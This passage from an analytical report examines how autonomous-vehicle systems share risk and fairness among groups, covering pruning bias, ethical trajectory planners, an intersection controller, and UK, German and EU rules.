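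*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) trained many copies of a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA images. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The error rates given below for the pruned networks are calculated from the relative increases that the paper reports.

| Error | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
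| Men wrongly called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Women wrongly called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 63% | 68% |
| Blond women missed | 19% | 27% |

After pruning, false alarms rose by half for men and by 6% for women, and they doubled for older men. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves average accuracy by reducing accuracy on rare features.

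The misses complicate this conclusion because they rose more for blond women, the more common group. Overall error rates rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Misses are usually more dangerous than false alarms in a pedestrian detector, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning would put the rarest pedestrians in the most danger. The evidence by age is clearer, with the overall error rate rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) also found that pruning does the most damage to rare and complex classes, across different datasets and pruning methods.

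The effect of pruning on bias depends heavily on how many weights engineers remove. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) pruned networks to less than 10% of their weights with no loss of accuracy and little increase in bias, but bias rose when they removed more. They also found ways to predict from the original network whether pruning would increase bias and which images it would affect, so a carmaker could check before installing the pruned version. The conflict is mainly about budget, because a larger chip would let the company prune less.

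### When no trade-off appears

A trade-off is unavoidable only if the system is Pareto efficient, meaning that it can't be improved for one group without getting worse for another. Many real systems fall short of this. Among the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested on street images, Faster R-CNN missed far fewer adults and children than RetinaNet. Replacing RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN would therefore help both groups, provided that it didn't cause too many false alarms or run too slowly.

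Cascade R-CNN is the only real alternative to Faster R-CNN. One of the two is better by 0.1 percentage points for adults and the other by 0.5 for children, and both differences are well within the sampling error for children.

Other evidence suggests that trade-offs are often mild. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied several methods for reducing bias to models that read medical images. Performance stayed mostly stable, though it dropped more on one of the image collections, and bias on chest X-rays tended to fall slightly. When Wilson and colleagues gave errors on darker-skinned pedestrians more weight in training, their detector improved for lighter-skinned pedestrians as well.

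The most promising remedies supply information that the system lacked. Pologe and colleagues' laser oximeter avoids the shift in wavelength that skin pigment causes, so it doesn't have to trade accurate readings on dark skin against accurate readings on light skin. Better headlights or a thermal camera might do something similar for detecting pedestrians at night. In Li and colleagues' tests, the miss rates for adults and children were both about 20 percentage points lower by day than at night, so both groups would gain if better equipment made detection as easy at night as by day. But the ratio of children's miss rate to adults' would rise from 1.7 to 2.2, so a regulator who compared ratios would judge that the system had become less fair.

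Zietlow and colleagues recommend repeatedly testing a model on new images and collecting more data on whichever group it performs worst on. This can improve a detector's performance on that group without reducing it on the others, provided the errors come from a shortage of data.

The conflicts differ in what it would take to remove them:

| Conflict | Kind of limit | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
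| Levelling down | Method | A minimum rate for every group |
| Fewer misses or fewer false alarms | Principle for a given detector, budget for a better one | A better sensor, gentler responses to doubtful figures |
| Incompatible fairness measures | Principle | Choosing the measure closest to the harm |
| Abstaining unevenly | Mostly method | Similar accuracy in every group before abstaining |
| Uneven protection from attacks | Partly principle, partly method | More weight for weak classes, a second kind of sensor |
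| Shrinking the model | Budget, and method up to a point | A larger chip, less pruning |

A limited budget can still force developers to choose between safety and fairness. Suppose the driverless car's developers can afford either to halve the children's rate or to cut the adults' rate by a fifth. Cutting the adults' rate prevents more dangerous failures, but it leaves children at 12.5 times the adults' risk, compared with 5 times if the developers halve the children's rate.

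## Total risk or a limit for each person: how risk may be shared

A system that lowers total deaths can still put some people in more danger than before. There are four common views about when this is acceptable, and they can lead to different choices of system. Safety engineers already use both total risk and limits for each person. In simulations, allowing slightly more harm to the car itself more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but a planner based only on the worst possible outcome increased that harm. Of the main European rules and proposals for autonomous systems, only one clearly requires that no group of road users be worse off.

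### Four views of acceptable risk

The simplest view is that the system with the fewest deaths is best, whoever dies. If people had to choose a system without knowing whether they would be a driver, a pedestrian or a wheelchair user, the one with the fewest deaths would give them the best chance of survival. Choosing any other system means more people die, and their lives matter as much as the lives a fairer system would save. But people do know which group they belong to, and a wheelchair user whose risk rises gets no share of the benefit to drivers.

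Others would limit the risk to each person and not allow anyone to be put above that limit, however much other people would benefit. This suits risks that people have not agreed to and cannot easily avoid, such as being hit while crossing the road. It also gives a regulator a clear reason to refuse a system that exceeds the limit. However, somebody has to choose the limit, and bringing a few people below it could lead to many more deaths elsewhere.

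A third approach gives priority to the people at greatest risk, who in traffic are often those who cause the least danger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) points out that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are light and slow. Applied strictly, though, this approach would accept a large loss to everyone else for a tiny gain to the people at greatest risk.

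The remaining view is that nobody should be worse off than with human drivers. Everyone then has a reason to accept the new system, or at least no reason to object to it. The weakness of this view is that it treats today's distribution of risk as a fair starting point, although pedestrians already bear a lot of danger that drivers create.

### How safety engineers combine limits and totals

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, described three kinds of criteria in a 2001 guide to its decisions. Equity-based criteria limit individual risk, on the premise that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Utility-based criteria compare the benefit of a safety measure with its cost. Technology-based criteria require the best available methods of control.

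The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines a limit on each person's risk with a comparison of costs and benefits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional cases. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

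These figures are guidelines, and HSE did not write them for ordinary road traffic, but they give a sense of scale. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) cites 7,522 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2022. In a population of about 333 million, that is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 44,000, which falls in HSE's middle range. This risk is an average, so someone who often walks beside fast roads at night could well be over the limit. HSE accounts for such differences by calculating the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard.

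According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers generally examine each hazard separately and reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable. Among vehicle standards, ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of the whole vehicle, while UL 4600 strongly recommends it.

Neither method limits the risk to one person. A wheelchair user exposed to ten hazards, each only just tolerable, could face ten times the tolerable level. Adding up all the vehicle's risks would not reveal this either, because the total also includes people exposed to fewer hazards.

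### A case on which the four views disagree

An invented city has a million people. Most travel by car, 90,000 mainly walk and 10,000 use wheelchairs. The city can replace its human drivers with one of four automated designs. The table gives each group's yearly risk of death per million people. HSE's limit for the public is 100 on this scale.

| | Human drivers | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
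|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car travellers (900,000) | 40 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Walkers (90,000) | 60 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Wheelchair users (10,000) | 160 | 200 | 90 | 150 | 50 |
| Deaths a year in the whole city | 43.0 | 15.5 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 32.0 |

Each view selects a different design:

- **Fewest deaths:** Design 1, although it raises wheelchair users' risk from 160 to 200.
- **A limit of 100, then fewest deaths:** Design 2, although it raises walkers' risk from 60 to 80.
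- **No group worse off, then fewest deaths:** Design 3, although wheelchair users remain above HSE's limit. Their risk is also ten times that of car travellers, compared with four times under human drivers.
- **Lowest risk for the worst-off group:** Design 4, although it causes more than twice as many deaths as Design 1.

The disagreement is sharpest between Designs 1 and 3. Every two years, Design 3 prevents one death among wheelchair users but allows nine more among car travellers. Someone who favours the lowest total will object to this exchange. A defender of Design 3 can reply that car travellers are much safer than before under either design, while Design 1 puts wheelchair users at greater risk to make other people safer. Giving extra weight to deaths in the worst-off group doesn't avoid the problem, because a wheelchair user's death would have to count more than nine times as much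 as a car traveller's to favour Design 3.

Only Design 4 both stays within the limit and leaves no group worse off. A city that insisted on both conditions would accept 16.5 more deaths a year than under Design 1. This is a strong reason to look for a fifth design before choosing, since engineers may be able to do better than these four.

### Positive risk balance

All four designs cause less harm than human drivers, which the German government's ethics commission on automated driving called a positive balance of risks in 2017. Koopman and Widen write that the car industry usually cites this criterion from the commission's report but not the report's other ethical restrictions. They add that Waymo and Cruise both relied mainly on this criterion when telling the public about safety.

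They object that a positive balance allows companies to move risk onto vulnerable people. Besides the earlier example in which pedestrian deaths double, they imagine a system that reduces total deaths but kills more emergency workers at the roadside. The emergency workers would be right to call this system less safe.

Koopman and Widen also mention a possible real case in San Francisco, where the fire department counted 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence that robotaxis shifted risk there, because the district is one of the country's busiest places for emergency crews. Even if robotaxis drove equally well everywhere, they would get in the way more often where there were more fire engines. The district's residents would still bear more of the delays, which is a reason to test new vehicles elsewhere first.

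The criterion has two further problems. Human drivers with comparable trips are hard to find, and a comparison per mile leaves out changes in how people travel. If robotaxis attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is as safe as a human-driven car.

Koopman and Widen propose safety constraints, which could include both positive risk balance and limits on individual risk. They accept that some constraints could reduce a system's net benefit, possibly even its net safety. The objection that a total can hide increased risk to one group is strongest when the total is only slightly below the human rate. A very large reduction leaves much less room for a hidden increase in any sizeable group, as Waymo's pedestrian figures showed.

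### A car that weighs other people's risk

Every car distributes risk by where and how fast it drives. A car between a truck and a cyclist can move towards the truck, which is more dangerous for its own passengers, or towards the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote software that makes this choice explicitly:

1. The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
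3. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path exists.
4. It gives each remaining path a cost that combines risk, comfort and progress, then takes the cheapest.
5. A moment later, it starts again.

The risk R to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm H, which runs from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes that person's velocity:

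change for A = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × speed at which A and B meet

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues converted such changes into harm using US crash data, with separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles.

The cost of a path's risk is

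J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

where the w's are weights and

- J_B is the average of everyone's risk, so a low value means low total risk
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people
- J_M is (largest H)^γ, the worst harm that the path could cause anyone, however unlikely, with γ ≥ 1 to reduce its influence
- J_R is Σ r_i × R_i, where r_i is person i's share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just below 1

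The choice of weights can change which way the car moves. Suppose that moving towards the truck gives the car a risk of 4 and the cyclist a risk of 2, while moving towards the cyclist gives the car a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 4. The average risk is 3 near the truck and 2.5 near the cyclist, and the difference between the two risks is 2 near the truck and 3 near the cyclist. If the other terms are the same for both paths, equal weights on average risk and equality favour moving towards the truck. With a weight of 0.53 on average risk and 0.12 on equality, the car moves towards the cyclist.

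Those two weights come from a survey in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024). On average, the 247 respondents gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst harm and 11.7% to equality. They were mostly young men from Germany, so the figures are a poor guide to what the public wants.

Geisslinger then ran planners with different aims through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and added up the harm from all collisions. The responsibility term played no part, because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react. In the table, "everyone else" also includes unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

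| What the planner minimises | Harm to own car | Harm to everyone else | Of which, unprotected road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey's weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Its own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
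| No explicit measure of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner caused more than twice as much harm to unprotected road users as the planner with the survey's weights. The weighted planner increased the harm to its own car by only 0.51 and slightly reduced the total harm. A carmaker could therefore protect pedestrians and cyclists much better with only a small increase in harm to its customers.

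But most of this benefit comes from simply counting everyone's risk. Minimising average risk alone gave a slightly lower total than the weighted planner did, and almost the same harm to unprotected road users. The difference between 1.58 and 1.50 could easily be due to one or two collisions.

The equality planner reduced the harm to unprotected road users by a further 0.69, but it increased the harm to its own car by 5.42. The total harm to all other road users hardly changed, so the planner made harm more equal mostly by levelling down.

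The planner that minimised the worst possible harm failed, even for the people it should have protected. It ignored probability, so it could accept a likely collision to avoid an unlikely but more severe one. This doesn't refute the principle of giving priority to the worst-off, because a planner could follow that principle by minimising the highest risk instead of the highest harm.

Many of the scenes were deliberately difficult, and other vehicles sometimes ran into the car because they could not brake. The totals are therefore useful for comparing planners but not for predicting injuries on real roads.

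#### A limit on each path

Geisslinger also tested the effect of setting a maximum acceptable risk. In one scene, the car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic when there was no limit, but stayed behind the scooter with a limit of 1 in 10 million. Across the 2,000 scenes, a limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced the weighted planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 but left the distribution of harm between groups much the same.

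This limit applies to a path lasting a couple of seconds, whereas HSE's applies to a person over a year. Someone who met 1,000 cars a year, each posing a risk of serious injury at the limit of 1 in 100,000, would have about a 1% chance of being seriously injured that year. Keeping the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a limit of about 1 in 10 million per encounter. A cap on each manoeuvre can therefore look strict but still allow a high risk to people who meet many cars.

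#### Objections and later planners

The responsibility term is the most questionable part of the design. It gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop. But children who run into the road also break the rules, as did the woman who died in Tempe, if crossing outside a crosswalk counts as a violation. Geisslinger and colleagues cap the discount below 100% and acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

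The harm formula also leaves out age, as ethics committees demand. A frail 80-year-old is more likely to die in a given collision than a healthy adult, so the software underestimates the older person's risk. Treating people identically here conflicts with protecting those in most danger.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo, in their reply *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The simulations support the second point, since minimising inequality and minimising average risk led to very different total risks.

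Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view, but another driver may not have seen the car or may be unable to predict what it will do. Their planner also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's movements. In one merging scene, it entered a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

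One study compared three versions of a self-driving car's planner in 683 simulated scenes. The version that balanced the car's risk against everyone else's exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the version that considered only the car's risk, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that considered only other people's risk did worst overall because it exposed the car to so much danger. The study scored the planners by their own estimates of risk rather than by injuries, which probably favours the version designed to minimise the combined score.

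Li and Okhrin trained a driving program by trial and error on recorded traffic. The training was designed to achieve good progress while keeping a weighted sum of measures of average risk, equality and worst harm below a limit. They report that the program reduced ethical risk compared with the alternatives they tested and still drove well. Because the limit applies to the weighted sum, a low average risk can still offset a high risk to one person.

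They also assume that the car perceives its surroundings reliably. A planner can share risk fairly only among the people its car has detected, so a child whom the detector misses is left out of its calculations. If cars miss children more often than adults, even a perfectly fair planner will expose children to more danger.

Everyday choices may matter more than rare emergencies. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about an automated car that is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line while its passenger is late for a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about obeying traffic rules. Many human drivers would probably agree, but a fleet repeats the same decision thousands of times a day, so even a small extra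 risk to each cyclist adds up.

### Taking turns at an intersection

Fairness can also concern waiting time instead of danger. Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fair and Safe*, designed a controller for connected automated vehicles at an intersection. Many times a second, a central computer chooses one vehicle to follow its planned path. It bases each vehicle's score p on how long the vehicle has waited, how long ago it last had a turn and how many recent turns it has had. It then calculates

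U_i = p_i − 1.5 × (average amount by which others' scores exceed p_i) − 0.5 × (average amount by which p_i exceeds others' scores) + 0.3 × v_i

where v_i measures how far the vehicle's speed is from the average. The vehicle with the highest U goes next.

The two middle terms come from research on people's dislike of inequality, but they have less effect than they seem to. Raising p_i by 1 point raises U_i by at least half a point, so without the speed term the vehicle with the highest score would still always go first. Which vehicle goes first probably depends mostly on the score itself and on a rule that normally excludes vehicles that have had half or more of the recent turns.

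A separate safety filter then changes the chosen vehicle's steering or acceleration if it is about to come too close to another vehicle. Shi and colleagues used simulations to compare the controller with a four-way stop and ordinary traffic lights. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when every vehicle has had the same number of turns. They also counted critical events, in which two vehicles came within 2 metres of each other.

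| Heavy traffic (new controller / comparison) | Jain's index | Average delay, seconds | Smallest gap, metres | Critical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop, even traffic | 0.95 / 0.84 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 3.42 / 3.47 | 0 / 0 |
| Four-way stop, very uneven traffic | 0.98 / 0.93 | 3.9 / 5.1 | 0.14 / 3.54 | 35 / 0 |
| Traffic lights, very uneven traffic | 0.95 / 0.80 | 4.1 / 7.1 | 0.27 / 1.02 | 42 / 28 |

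No vehicles collided in any of the simulations, and the new controller was both fairer and faster. Shi and colleagues conclude that fairness need not reduce safety. But the filter was supposed to keep vehicles at least 2 metres apart, and two passed within 14 centimetres of each other. On a real road, a wet surface or a slight sensor error could cause a crash at that distance.

The filter allowed this because it can relax its safety limit. Shi and colleagues let it do so by an adjustable amount β so that the calculation always has a solution. The calculation penalizes values of β other than the preset value of 1, so the filter relaxes the limit somewhat even when it doesn't have to.

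The lost safety margin may be due to higher throughput rather than fairness. With even traffic, the controller was much fairer than the four-way stop and kept almost the same minimum gap. With very uneven traffic, it let through 3,480 vehicles an hour instead of 1,440, and moving so many vehicles through the same space brings them closer together. Shi and colleagues did not run the same controller without its fairness rules, so their simulations can't separate the effect of fairness from that of throughput. They also did not test how much a stricter filter would increase delays or make them less equal.

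### What the rules require

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns total risk, which could fall even if some people faced more risk than before.

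The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes to hold automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver and no higher. Officials would judge a vehicle mainly by its behaviour, such as how well it anticipates hazards. The department expects vehicles that meet this standard to make the roads safer overall. That is plausible, but a vehicle could pass a test of typical behaviour and still drive badly around wheelchair users if the test leaves them out.

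Mondaq lists most of the ten draft principles, including improving road safety "for all" and interacting safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones. These two come closer to protecting every group, but neither limits the risk to any one group. The minister must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association.

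Disabled people may have had little influence on the draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that 65 organisations responded to an earlier call for evidence, none of which was a disability group.

Germany's ethics commission combined a test of total harm with protections for individuals. Its 2017 rules allow the approval of automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, but they put the protection of individuals above overall benefit. In an unavoidable accident, software may not choose victims by age, sex or physical condition, or offset one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be acceptable. The rules are not law, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

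A car may still slow down near children under this ban. The ban concerns whom a car may hit when it cannot avoid everyone, whereas slowing down makes a collision less likely.

The strongest recommendation came from the European Commission's expert group, which advised in 2020 that no category of road user should be at greater risk than with conventional driving. The group's advice, which is not binding, also allows cars to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users. Suryana and colleagues criticise the group's advice on crash dilemmas because it assumes that a crash is unavoidable and offers less help with routine decisions.

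The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to keep both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk acceptable. They must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, check their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and make the system robust against errors. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't say how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

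These duties do not apply directly to cars, but the EU must take them into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles. As passed, the Act applies them directly from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The US draft guidance on pulse oximeters is more specific about groups, because it would limit how much a device's bias may vary with skin tone.

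| Rule | Safety on average | Safety for every group | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Draft UK safety principles | Yes | Suggested, with no limit | Not yet in force |
| German ethics commission | Yes | Protects individuals, with no limit on risk | Partly, through later law |
| EU expert group | Yes | Yes, compared with conventional driving | No |
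| EU AI Act | Overall risk must be acceptable | Makers must consider groups, with no limit | Yes, but only indirectly for cars |

In the invented city, Design 1 would meet the UK Act's aim of safer roads and the German requirement of less harm than human driving. It would fail the EU expert group's test if wheelchair users count as a category of road user, because their risk rises from 160 to 200 per million. The UK's other aim uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would probably put wheelchair users at less risk than the average driver does. Design 1 would therefore fail to meet that aim if officials compared risk separately for each group, but it could pass if they compared only totals.
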